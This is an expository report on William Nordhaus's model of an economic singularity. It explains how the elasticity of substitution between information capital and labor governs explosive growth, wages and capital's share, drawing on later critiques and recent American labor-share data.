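# William Nordhaus's model of an economic singularity: substitution of information for labor and capital

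## Nordhaus's question and the terms needed to follow his answer

William Nordhaus's model of an economic singularity sets out the conditions under which fast progress in computing would make a whole economy's growth accelerate without limit. Nordhaus (1941–2026) taught economics at Yale University and became known for models linking the economy and the climate, which earned him a share of the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences. The singularity paper grew out of his long-standing interests in the history of computing costs and the uneven growth of productivity across industries.

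Nordhaus first set out the model in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation that circulates economists' work before peer review. Nordhaus (2017) revised the paper under the same title, reworking the tests and narrowing the main claim. Nordhaus (2021) is the version published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. All three open with the opposite of a singularity, stagnation, which economists since Malthus have feared would come from exhausted resources, overpopulation or a dwindling stock of great inventions. Nordhaus wanted a way to tell from ordinary statistics whether an economy was on a stagnating, steady or accelerating path.

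Both drafts conclude that the singularity is "not near". Nordhaus listed the signs that an economy approaching a singularity should show and checked American data for them. Five of seven tests were negative in the 2015 draft, and four of six were negative or ambiguous in the 2017 draft, which used a partly different list. The same two tests were positive both times. Capital owners' share of national income was rising slowly, and so was the share of information capital (computers, software and related equipment) in all capital. Nordhaus extrapolated both trends and found that they would take roughly a century or more to reach the levels associated with a singularity. He rightly called one of these projections "clearly a primitive exercise". The data also stop around 2015, so they don't cover any economic effects of later AI systems.

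Nordhaus made one substantial change between the drafts. In 2015 he wrote that a singularity could arise from consumer demand as well as from production. By 2017 he had concluded that easy substitution in consumption can raise growth, but only production can make it rise without bound.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

Computer scientists used the word "singularity" before economists did, to mean the point at which machines surpass human intelligence. Nordhaus quotes the mathematician Irving Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines than people can, so people would never need to invent anything again. A common milestone toward that point is a cheap computer with the processing capacity of a human brain. Nordhaus put that capacity at about 10¹⁸ computations per second, and warned that speed does not easily turn into intelligence.

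In his theory, Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean that the growth rate of output rises without bound. The rate stays finite at every date, so his use of the word is looser than the mathematical one. For his practical tests he needed a threshold that a real economy could reach, so he chose growth above 20% a year, at which output doubles in less than four years.

One kind of singularity can occur without the other. Superintelligent machines might exist in an economy that grows at an ordinary pace, if output still depended on things the machines could not supply. The growth model includes a kind of capital that improves fast and a number for how readily that capital replaces workers, but nothing that refers to intelligence. Nordhaus connects the two meanings at the end of the 2017 draft, where he writes that better computers would lead to a singularity only if AI could cover all human activities,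 including laying hands on patients and reading bedtime stories to children.

### Why cheaper computing need not speed up the economy

Nordhaus estimated that the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. At that rate, the cost would have fallen by a factor of about 10²⁴ over those 74 years, but the axis of his chart covers only sixteen powers of ten. A 53% yearly rise in the amount of computation a dollar buys fits the chart much better, and corresponds to a fall in cost of about 35% a year.

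Computer scientists project this trend indefinitely and expect the rest of the economy to follow. Nordhaus replied that the trend need not affect aggregate growth, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". Consumers need food as well as information, and producers also need labor, energy and natural resources. In the 2015 draft, Nordhaus wrote that this holds for "most" goods and services "at least with today's technologies", but in 2017 he changed "most" to "all".

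His reply rests on the fact that progress in one product counts toward aggregate growth in proportion to its share of spending. Nordhaus estimated that computers made up about 2% of consumption in 2000 and that their relative price was falling by about 10% a year, which adds about 0.2 percentage points to growth. If buyers respond to falling prices by shifting heavily toward computing, its share of spending rises and so does aggregate growth. If they respond weakly, that share shrinks even as computers improve, and growth depends increasingly on the sl slower-improving things that people still need.

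Two inputs, or two goods, are *elastic substitutes* when a fall in the price of one makes buyers use so much more of it that they spend a larger share of their budget on it. They are *inelastic substitutes* when use rises too little to increase that share. Nordhaus's central claim is that growth will rise, "perhaps extremely rapidly", if information and conventional inputs or goods are elastic substitutes in production or in consumption. Without elastic substitution in production, growth can rise only to a limit. If the two are inelastic substitutes in both production and consumption, further improvement in information technology will "eventually be irrelevant to the economy".

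### The basic terms

The *elasticity of substitution* measures this as the percentage by which buyers change the ratio in which they use two things when their relative price changes by 1%. If margarine becomes 1% cheaper relative to butter and a baker raises the ratio of margarine to butter by 3%, the elasticity is 3. For left and right shoes it is practically zero, because people buy them in pairs whatever their relative price. When the elasticity is one, the fall in price and the rise in quantity cancel, so the baker divides the budget between butter and margarine as before. Two things are called elastic substitutes if their elasticity is above one and inelastic substitutes if it is below one. The usual symbol for the elasticity in production is σ (sigma), and this report uses ε (epsilon) for the elasticity in consumption.

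*Effective capital* is the quantity of capital, K, multiplied by its productivity, A. If an office replaces its ten computers with ten that are twice as fast, K stays the same but effective capital, AK, doubles. Technical progress that has the same effect as adding capital is called *capital-augmenting progress*, and h is its yearly rate. Nordhaus assumed that all progress in his production model takes this form. He also reduced the inputs to two, information capital and labor, and counted everything else that production needs, including land, energy and conventional machinery, as labor.

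*Capital's share*, α, is the part of income that goes to the owners of capital. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and power, and $65 goes to the bakers and $35 to the owner of the ovens, capital's share is 35%. Under perfect competition, each input earns what it adds to output, so capital's share also measures how much output rises when capital increases. In the bakery, 1% more ovens would raise output by 0.35%. Nordhaus relied on the assumption of perfect competition when he used published income shares to measure this effect, but real markets are not perfectly competitive.

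The last term is the *CES function*, short for constant elasticity of substitution, which Kenneth Arrow and colleagues introduced in 1961. It is a formula for output in which σ has the same value everywhere. In a CES bakery it is as easy to replace bakers with ovens when there are fifty ovens per baker as when there is one. No real bakery is like that, and Nordhaus himself saw no reason why the elasticity in a real economy should stay constant over time. But the function isolates the one number his argument depends on. With output Y, labor L and a weight a between zero and one for capital, it reads:

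Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

### A thousandfold increase in effective capital

Suppose the capital weight is 1/3 and the economy starts with one unit of effective capital and one unit of labor. Output is then 1 for any value of σ, and capital's share is also 1/3. Effective capital then grows to 1,000 times its initial level while labor stays fixed. If effective capital grew by 53% a year, this would take about sixteen years.

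With σ = 0.5, ρ equals −1. The capital term inside the brackets drops from 1/3 to 1/3,000, the labor term stays at 2/3, and output is one divided by their sum, or about 1.5. Even an infinite number of ovens would only remove the remaining 1/3,000, so the bakery's output can never rise above 1.5 with the same number of bakers.

When σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but its limit as σ approaches one is the simpler Cobb–Douglas function, Y = (AK)^(1/3) × L^(2/3). Output is then the cube root of 1,000, which is 10.

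With σ = 1.25, ρ is 0.2. A thousand to the power 0.2 is about 3.98, a third of that is 1.33, and adding the labor term gives 1.99. The fifth power of 1.99 is about 31.5.

The same calculation for smaller and larger increases gives these multiples of the starting output:

| Effective capital multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.44 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 10 | 31.5 |
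| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 100 | 7,455 |

The economies with σ = 1 and σ = 1.25 are similar in size after a tenfold increase, but after a millionfold increase one is 75 times the size of the other. A small difference in σ, which would be hard to detect statistically early on, largely determines how big the economy eventually becomes.

The first column also shows what "irrelevant" means in Nordhaus's claim. The economy with σ = 0.5 keeps the 50% it gained but cannot gain any more from the same source.

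An elasticity of substitution (σ) above one is a strong assumption because it means that production could do without labor entirely, along with all the other inputs that Nordhaus grouped with labor. If labor is zero and σ is one or below, the formula gives zero output, however much capital there is. With σ = 1.25 and effective capital at 1,000, output without any workers is still about 4.1 times its starting level. This is why Nordhaus's remark about AI covering all human activities fits the model, although the model contains no intelligent machines. Anyone who thinks that some human task or raw material will always be indispensable has a reason to doubt that σ can stay above one indefinitely.

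### Herbert Simon's earlier argument

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and a leading economist, anticipated the two-input model in *The Shape of Automation* (1965). Simon called himself a technological radical and believed that within his own time "computers will be able to do anything a man can do". Yet he expected only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Nordhaus thought the two statements hard to reconcile, because productivity would probably accelerate a great deal if computers could do everything people do.

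Simon's argument concerned who gains from automation. Suppose a dollar's worth of output takes 70 cents of labor and 30 cents of capital, and a new machine halves the labor needed. At the old wage and interest rate, the same output now costs 65 cents. Competition eliminates the 35-cent profit, so wages or the return on capital must rise until the cost equals the price again. Simon held that people readily supply more capital when its return rises, which keeps the interest rate roughly where it was, whereas the supply of labor hardly responds to the wage. The wage therefore rises, and in this example it doubles. Nordhaus accepted an important result of this reasoning, that technical progress cannot lower both the return on capital and wages.

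Simon mostly expected progress to continue at its past pace. In a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in May 1966, replying to the economist Robert Heilbroner's review of the book, he wrote that technology had advanced rapidly for half a century, at nearly the same pace as in his own day, and that unemployment was below 4% at the end of that period. He projected average incomes of $14,000 for 1986, $28,000 for 2006 and $112,000 for 2046. These figures double every twenty years, growing about 3.5% a year without accelerating. He thought the economic problems of his own generation and the next would be ones of scarcity.

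Nordhaus traced the mistake to a further assumption, that capital's share of income would stay nearly constant. In the CES function, that share stays constant while effective capital grows faster than labor only if σ is exactly one, the case in the middle column of the table. Simon had no formal model at this step, so he did not see that he had chosen a special case. Nordhaus kept Simon's economy, with its two inputs and a single product that people can consume or invest, but let capital's share change.

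## Substitution in production: when growth becomes explosive

Nordhaus took the standard model of economic growth and made all technical progress capital-augmenting. Output is Y = F(AK, L), where F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both effective capital AK and labor L doubles output. People save and invest a fixed fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, so capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ. Labor grows at a constant rate n, and A, the productivity of capital, grows at a constant rate h.

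Effective capital grows at h plus the growth rate of capital itself. Weighting the growth of each input by its share of income, α for capital and 1 − α for labor, gives the growth rate of output, g:

g = α(h + sY/K − δ) + (1 − α)n

Since s, δ, h and n are constants, growth can change only when capital's share, α, or the ratio of output to capital, Y/K, changes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how both change as effective capital outgrows labor.

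### Three long-run outcomes

When σ is below one, α falls toward zero and growth falls to n. An economy with a constant workforce eventually stops growing, even if its computers still improve by 10% a year.

When σ is exactly one, α stays constant. Capital and output eventually grow at the same rate, so g can stand in for the growth of capital: g = α(h + g) + (1 − α)n. Solving for g gives:

g = n + hα/(1 − α)

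With α = 1/3, h = 10% and n = 0, growth settles at 5% a year. Better machines contribute 3.3 percentage points directly. Higher output also lets people invest in more capital, which contributes the other 1.7 points.

When σ is above one, α rises toward one and output approaches cAK, where c is a constant. Y/K then approaches cA, and the growth rate approaches:

g = h − δ + scA

The last term grows as fast as A does, so with h = 10% it doubles about every seven years. Suppose δ is 5% and the last term has also reached 5%, so the economy is growing by 10% a year. Annual growth then rises to 15% after seven years, 25% after fourteen, 45% after twenty-one and 85% after twenty-eight. Nordhaus found this so surprising that he simulated the model to make sure it was not a mistake. With σ = 1.25, growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years.

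Growth becomes explosive because capital can be produced. People invest part of their output in new machines, which produce more output, and each generation of machines is more productive than the last. Labor normally limits this loop because nobody can manufacture workers, but when σ is above one, that limit gradually disappears.

How gradual this is depends on σ. In the CES function, c equals a^(σ/(σ−1)). With a capital weight a of 1/3, c is 1/243 for σ = 1.25 but only about 1/2,800,000 for σ = 1.08. If A grows by 10% a year, it takes about 93 years to make up the difference, so an elasticity barely above one still leads to the same explosion, but that much later.

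### Unbounded growth and infinite output

An elasticity above one does not by itself make growth explosive. If A stops growing, h is zero and the last term stays constant, so growth settles at scA − δ, or at n if that is higher. Davidson (2021) also concluded in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that with σ above one, accumulating capital produces at most steady exponential growth in the long run. Nordhaus wrote that his result holds "as long as effective capital grows faster than labor". This condition is too broad because saving alone can meet it, while growth accelerates without limit only if machines also keep improving.

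In the explosive case, output grows roughly as an exponential of an exponential, but it remains finite at every date. Kendiukhov (2020) noted in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* that Nordhaus had not distinguished this growth from growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. In Kendiukhov's own model, AI takes over its own design once it matches human engineers, and from then on its growth rate is proportional to its level. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, about 2.2 years with his illustrative numbers. In Nordhaus's economy, the growth rate doubles every seven years, regardless of the economy's size. Kendiukhov also analyzed a variant that grows as an exponential of an exponential and concluded that it never reaches a singularity in his sense.

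### Does the elasticity exceed one?

Nordhaus estimated σ for the American non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2014 by comparing the ratio of capital's share to labor's share with the amount of capital per unit of labor. Assuming that progress favored neither input, his estimate was 1.08. When he added a time trend to allow for progress that steadily favored one input, it was 0.66. This assumption affects the estimates more than the choice of period does. All six estimates with a trend are below one, while those without a trend are above one for the whole period and for the years after 1965.

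The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody observes productivity of this kind directly. Let B be the productivity of labor, which Nordhaus held constant in his growth model. In the CES function, the ratio of capital's share to labor's share is proportional to (AK/BL)^((σ−1)/σ). Suppose capital per worker rises by 2% a year and the ratio of the shares rises by 0.4% a year. If A and B grow equally fast, σ must be 1.25. But σ = 0.5 fits just as well if B grows 2.4 percentage points faster than A. Capital's share then rises because effective capital grows more slowly than effective labor, which makes capital the scarcer input.

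The second explanation would weaken Nordhaus's argument in two ways, because σ would be below one and most progress would be in labor's productivity. Some support for it comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), who calculated in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the productivity of labor in American private business rose by 2.3% a year from 1950 to 2023, while the productivity of capital fell by 1.0% a year. This finding is surprising given the spread of computers, and they offer an explanation for it, but taken at face value it contradicts the assumption that all progress is capital-augmenting.

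Other estimates of σ vary, but most are below one. Nordhaus cited a 2014 estimate of about 1.25 by Karabarbounis and Neiman, and a 2008 survey by Robert Chirinko, who judged that the weight of the evidence favored a value below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues with a mean of 0.3, estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval, and estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young. For capital as a whole, the evidence is against Nordhaus's condition.

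However, capital as a whole includes warehouses and trucks, while Nordhaus's model concerns information capital. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) raises this objection to using economy-wide estimates to predict the effects of AI, and *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) applies it to Oberfield and Raval's figures in particular.

Nordhaus therefore made separate calculations for information capital. He found an elasticity of 1.57 for information-processing equipment over 1929–2015, but only 0.71 for 2000–2015. In the later period, the elasticity was 0.60 for computers alone and 1.25 for software. He presented these figures as the elasticity between information capital and "other inputs", but he calculated them from each asset's share of all private capital and its price relative to other capital. They measure how readily businesses buy computers in place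 of other assets, so even a high figure would not show that computers can replace workers. For example, a company that replaces its filing cabinets with a database may need as many clerks as before.

Jones and Tonetti looked at a more relevant quantity, the share of income in American private business that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful. We would expect this if computers and everything else were inelastic substitutes.

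There is very little evidence about AI itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well computing power replaces researchers in AI companies, but the answer so far depends on how one measures the input. With raw computing power as the input, σ was 2.58, which would make computing power an excellent replacement for researchers. With experiments at the scale of the most advanced models as the input, σ was −0.10, an impossible value that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make computing power useless without researchers.

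### Progress at a constant rate

In the growth model, A rises by h every year without anyone doing research. Economists who explicitly model research doubt that technology can advance without effort. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models of advanced AI, sets out a common model of research in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(−β)L^λ. Here L is the number of researchers, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much additional researchers help. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce.

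Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 1/3 for λ/β in the whole economy. At that ratio, keeping h at 10% would require 30% more researchers every year, which could not continue for long. For semiconductors, the ratio may be as high as 5, and 2% more researchers a year would be enough. Nordhaus's assumption is much more plausible for computer chips than for technology in general, but even for chips it requires a research workforce that never stops growing.

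A constant h is too optimistic if people must do the research, but too cautious if machines can do it, because more output then allows more investment in machines, which makes technology advance faster and raises output again. Trammell and Korinek give a condition for this loop to drive output to infinity in finite time. Let output be proportional to AK^α, and let the growth rate of A be proportional to A^(−β)K^ξ, so that ξ measures how strongly additional capital speeds up research. The explosion occurs if ξ/(1 − α) is greater than β. In Nordhaus's explosive case, α approaches one, so ξ/(1 − α) grows without limit and eventually exceeds any fixed β.

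This conclusion does not hold in some models of research. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which experiments must be done in sequence, so adding researchers, human or artificial, cannot raise the rate of progress above a ceiling. If such a ceiling keeps h constant while machines also take over production, the result is Nordhaus's exponential of an exponential.

### One elasticity for a whole economy

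Because land, energy and minerals count as labor in Nordhaus's model, a single σ has to describe both how well computers replace a nurse and how well they replace a copper mine. Nordhaus recognized the problem of physical limits and replied that the resources needed for a given output can shrink as fast as output grows. His example was the energy needed for computation, which has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC of the 1940s. Computation favors his argument because, unlike food and buildings, it is not near any minimum weight or size.

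But a fixed resource need not prevent very fast growth. Trammell and Korinek considered an economy in which machines can replace all workers but land remains necessary, with an elasticity of one between land and everything else. If land earns 5% of income, growth settles at twenty times the rate of technical progress. Progress of 1% a year would then produce growth of 20% a year, which is Nordhaus's practical threshold, although growth would never become unbounded.

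The more fundamental alternative, which Jones and Tonetti chose, is to drop the single elasticity and model production as a list of tasks. In their model every task is necessary, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Within a task, workers and machines are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. The scarcest tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", limit total output. If machines did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, output would rise by less than a fifth.

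Nordhaus himself gave a good example of a weak link. Going from two pilots to one doubles labor productivity in a cockpit, but going from one to none makes it infinite.

The task model also explains the strange fall in the productivity of capital. When firms automate a task, they spread their machines over more tasks and concentrate their workers on fewer. This makes labor appear more productive and capital less so in a calculation that treats all capital as one input and all labor as another. Jones and Tonetti found the opposite at the level of individual tasks. In private business, the productivity of machines grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. They calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output growth that additional capital and labor do not explain)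 up to 2023.

These numbers are only as reliable as what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. When they halved the resulting rate of automation as a check, the minimum lead of machines over workers in private business fell from 3.6 points to 0.1.

The version of the model used to project future growth includes research, which firms can also automate. In one simulation, machines improve at the same rate as they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve at the same rate as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches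 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some necessary tasks always require people. These results come from the March 2026 draft, which carries a warning that the numbers may change.

Long-run growth depends on whether some tasks always require people. If people must do 3% of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. This is close to what Nordhaus predicted for σ below one. If machines can do every task, output becomes proportional to effective capital, as in Nordhaus's explosive case. Both outcomes are possible with the same elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, which slows the transition but does not determine the long-run outcome.

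Automating new tasks weakens the inference from past estimates of σ. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them for tasks they have already automated, and they also give machines new tasks. The second response makes capital and labor better substitutes than the tasks are for one another, and it has no obvious stopping point. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy where production generates data, data improves AI, and better AI takes over more tasks. They prove that output can reach infinity in finite time even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another. They contrast this with Nordhaus's result, because capital and labor need not be elastic substitutes throughout the process.

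Trammell and Korinek give a simpler example. Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between equipment and labor, σ, is one, and that a robot able to replace a worker exists but is too expensive. If equipment's share of income is 1/3, the robot becomes worth buying once capital per worker exceeds half the robot's price. An economist would estimate σ at one before that point, but afterward capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin. Even perfect data from the earlier period would not have revealed the coming change.

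New kinds of work might keep people necessary, a possibility Nordhaus discussed as a race between automating tasks and inventing new ones. Trammell and Korinek answer that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so a machine with all of them could do the new tasks too. Their argument is convincing, but it doesn't establish when such machines will exist or what they will cost.

This is also where Jones and Tonetti's most direct critic disagrees with them. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% annual growth by 2040, on the grounds that general-purpose robots will match typical workers around 2030. Growth would then be limited by remaining weak links like energy, rather than by the difficulty of replacing human labor. The forecast relies mainly on the speed of recent AI progress and the expectation that it will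 carry over to physical work. Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, can't rule that out. But the post doesn't estimate how tightly energy and materials would limit an economy run by robots, which it would need to do to support a forecast of 30% growth.

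## What happens to capital's share, wages and the return on capital

In the explosive case, capital's share of income approaches 100%, but workers in Nordhaus's simulation still become extraordinarily rich because total income grows so fast. He assumed a constant workforce, capital-augmenting progress of 10% a year and σ = 1.25. Growth passed 20% a year when capital's share passed 80%, and by year 80 wages were growing by 200% a year.

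The average wage equals labor's share of income times output per worker. If output per worker rises tenfold while labor's share halves, wages rise fivefold. In the CES function, a competitive wage is (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1/σ), so wages grow at 1/σ times the growth rate of output per worker, or 80% as fast when σ = 1.25. Labor's share falls because wages grow more slowly than output per worker, but wages still rise faster every year.

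This happens because machines and workers are good but imperfect substitutes at this elasticity. As more machines are added to a fixed number of workers, each worker has more equipment to use and adds more to output.

The table continues the earlier example, in which the capital weight is 1/3 and labor stays fixed. Each cell gives capital's share of income, followed by wages as a multiple of their starting level.

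| Effective capital multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8%; 2.04 | 33%; 2.15 | 44%; 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.05%; 2.25 | 33%; 10 | 67%; 15.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005%; 2.25 | 33%; 100 | 89%; 1,253 |

After a thousandfold increase, workers receive 99.95% of all income in the first economy and a third of it in the third, but those in the third earn seven times as much as those in the first. After a tenfold increase, wages are nearly the same in all three economies, while capital's share ranges from 5% to 44%. This supports Nordhaus's decision to use income shares to look for an approaching singularity.

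With σ = 1.25, capital's share reaches 80% only after effective capital has grown almost 33,000-fold. By then, output per worker has risen about 410-fold and wages about 120-fold. For labor's share to fall to 1%, output per worker would have to rise more than a billionfold.

### When wages stop rising or fall

As σ increases, 1/σ approaches zero and wages respond less to growth. If machines and workers are perfect substitutes, output is the sum of what each produces. An extra worker then adds the same amount however many machines there are, so wages stay flat while output grows explosively.

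Wages can fall only if the model is extended, which Nordhaus did by splitting labor into skilled and unskilled workers. In his first case, information capital is a perfect substitute for unskilled workers and a good but imperfect one for skilled workers. An unskilled worker can then earn no more than it costs to hire a machine for the same work, and the machine gets cheaper every year. Skilled workers are in the same position as all workers in the original model, so their wages soar.

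In the thousandfold example, effective capital and unskilled labor together grow from one unit to 1,000, with σ = 1.25 between them and skilled labor. Skilled wages rise about 16-fold and unskilled wages fall by 94%. In this model, unskilled wages approach a floor above zero because each unit of effective capital always adds at least a small constant amount to output. With these numbers, the floor is 1/81 of their starting level. In practice, people would stop working long before wages fell that far if they had other income, such as public support. Nordhaus drew the same conclusion, although the 2017 draft has "skilled" where the argument requires "unskilled".

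Nordhaus's historical parallel is the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could add several columns of figures at once. John D. Rockefeller was a champion at it before he went into oil. Mechanical calculators eliminated demand for this skill, but people who had it could do other work, while unskilled workers in the model have no other work to move to.

Nordhaus also considered the reverse case, in which computers replace doctors and professors but people are still needed for unskilled work, such as plugging in the machines. The displaced professionals can take unskilled jobs, so everyone ends up in a single labor market and the original model applies again. Wages eventually soar for all, with much less inequality than in the first case, because doctors can move into orderlies' jobs much more easily than orderlies can become doctors.

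Even with only one kind of labor, wages can fall if firms automate tasks that people used to do. Nordhaus discusses a 2016 model of this by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In their model, with a fixed amount of capital, automation lowers labor's share of income, but it lowers wages only if output rises too little to make up for the smaller share. Suppose that each task takes a constant share of spending, that workers receive 60% of income, and that machines take over a tenth of their tasks. Labor's share drops to 54%, so output per worker must rise by more than 11% to keep wages from falling. If machines do the work for 20% less on average, output rises by only about 1% and wages fall by about 9%. If they do it for a tenth of the cost, output rises by about 15% and wages rise by about 3%. Automating the same tasks is therefore worse for workers when the machines save less money.

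The conditions for a falling labor share and for falling wages also differ when progress makes workers more productive. With a fixed capital stock, such progress lowers labor's share if σ is below one, but it lowers wages only if σ is below capital's share. If a bakery's bakers suddenly work twice as fast, there may be too few ovens for an extra baker to add much. With a capital share of 1/3, wages would fall only if σ were below 1/3. That is very low, but the mean estimate in the meta-analysis that Jones and Tonetti cite is 0.3.

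Saving limits these losses. Simon showed that technical progress cannot lower both wages and the return on capital, so the return must rise whenever progress makes wages fall. A higher return encourages people to build more machines, and if they build enough to bring the return back to its old level, wages end up higher than before. This may explain why Jeffrey Sachs, Seth Benzell and Guillermo LaGarda found that robots are more likely to harm young workers and future generations when the saving rate is low. Nordhaus also cites their 2015 model of a robotic economy, which produced this finding.

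### The return on capital

Nordhaus mistakenly states in both drafts that the return on capital falls to zero as growth accelerates, but in his own equations it rises without limit.

The statement introduces a passage on the "euthanasia of the laboring classes", a phrase Nordhaus adapted from John Maynard Keynes. Keynes expected people to accumulate so much capital that its return would become very low. This would mean the "euthanasia of the rentier", the person who lives off interest and dividends. Nordhaus correctly observed that Keynes had described an economy with σ below one, in which capital's share also falls to zero. Nordhaus reversed the conclusion about capital's share but kept Keynes's conclusion that the return would become very low.

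In Nordhaus's model, capital's share cannot approach one while the return on capital falls to zero. Capital's share equals the return before depreciation multiplied by the ratio of capital to output, K/Y. In the explosive case, Y/K approaches cA, so K/Y shrinks toward zero as machines improve. If the return also fell to zero, so would capital's share. For the share to approach one, the return must approach cA before depreciation, or cA − δ after it. Because A rises by 10% a year, the return rises too.

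In the earlier example, the economy grows by 10% a year and δ = 5%. If people save 20% of their income, the return on capital is 20% a year. Seven years later growth is 15% and the return is 45%, and seven years after that they are 25% and 95%. With σ = 1 and the same rates of saving, wear and progress, the return would settle at about 12%. With σ below one, it would fall, as Keynes expected. It would even become negative, because people who save a fixed fraction of their income would keep replacing machines that no longer earn enough to cover their wear.

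This affects the comparison between the return on capital, r, and the growth rate, g, which Nordhaus took up in the 2015 draft. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated when r exceeds g, because owners who reinvest most of their returns grow richer faster than everyone else. If r fell to zero while growth accelerated, g would be far above r and this pressure toward concentration would disappear. In the explosive case, however, r − g approaches (1 − s)cA − h, which eventually becomes positive and keeps growing. In the example, the gap widens from 10 percentage points to 30 and then 70. People who live off capital and save most of their returns are therefore among those who gain most from Nordhaus's singularity, rather than disappearing as Keynes expected rentiers to do.

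### Who receives capital's income

A falling labor share need not make people poor. Nordhaus pointed out that capital's income still reaches people as long as corporations own most machines and people or institutions own the corporations. Governments can also take part of it in taxes. Average income would therefore grow as fast as output per person.

How much capital each person owns matters more and more. In the example with a capital weight of 1/3, output per worker rises from 1.5 times the wage at the start to five times the wage when capital's share reaches 80%. A household with wages and an average amount of capital keeps up with the economy, but a household with only wages falls steadily behind, even though its income has risen 120-fold.

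Nordhaus didn't predict who the owners would be. He wondered whether the gains would go to the innovators who design machines and software, to wealthy people who "subvert institutions", or to the last people whose work still complements machines, "perhaps as gardeners or butlers". He thought the answer depended on politics, taxes, benefits and inheritance, which his model leaves out.

The model can still be used to estimate the cost of compensating the losers. This estimate uses the case in which unskilled wages fall by 94%, and assumes that unskilled workers originally received the whole third of income that doesn't go to skilled workers. After the thousandfold increase, about 1.5% of capital's income would be enough to restore their old wages. After only a tenfold increase, when their wages have fallen by 68%, it would take about 23%. Because compensation would take a much larger share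 of capital's income early on, the hardest period politically would come before most of the growth. By then, the owners of capital might already have the influence over institutions that Nordhaus worried about.

### Capital's share in American data

Nordhaus measured capital's share as all income other than pay and benefits, so it includes depreciation, mineral royalties and some income that people earn by working. He estimated that this share had risen by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 in the American economy as a whole. At that pace, it would rise from about 40% to 80% by around 2100, give or take twenty years depending on the period used to estimate the trend. He considered the estimated rise an upper bound, since part of it might come from housing or measurement errors.

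More recent data give almost the same date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put labor's share in the non-farm business sector at 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau revised this to 52.8% in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) compares this with 63.9% in early 2000. The share of income that does not go to labor has risen by about 0.42 percentage points a year since then, and at that rate would reach 80% around 2104.

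A broader measure is also at a record low. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That figure covers the whole economy but counts only employees, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure also includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their work, so the two levels are not comparable, although both have fallen.

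The decline in labor's share looks different from the one in Nordhaus's simulation, where wages rise rapidly but output per worker rises even faster. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, American output per hour rose by 2.2%, but hourly pay fell by 0.1% after inflation. In the model with σ = 1.25, pay would have risen by about 1.8%. Much of the latest drop in labor's share came from prices rising faster than labor costs. In the business sector as a whole, the price of output rose by 4.7% over the year, while labor costs per unit of output rose by 1.4%.

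Longer periods show no acceleration either. Output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947. Nordhaus's figures show that private-sector wages, measured against the price of output, grew by 2.6% a year in the 1990s but by only 1.5% a year from 2000 to 2013.

Recent figures can yield an elasticity above one. From 2017 to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour in the business sector rose by 20.2%, while hourly pay rose by 12.6% relative to the price of output. If all progress were capital-augmenting and markets were perfectly competitive, σ would be about 1.55. But higher profit margins would produce the same pattern without any change in technology, and International Business Times reports that corporate profits have reached a record share of income. Computers are also an unlikely cause, because Jones and Tonetti find that computers'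 share of business income has fallen since the late 1990s.

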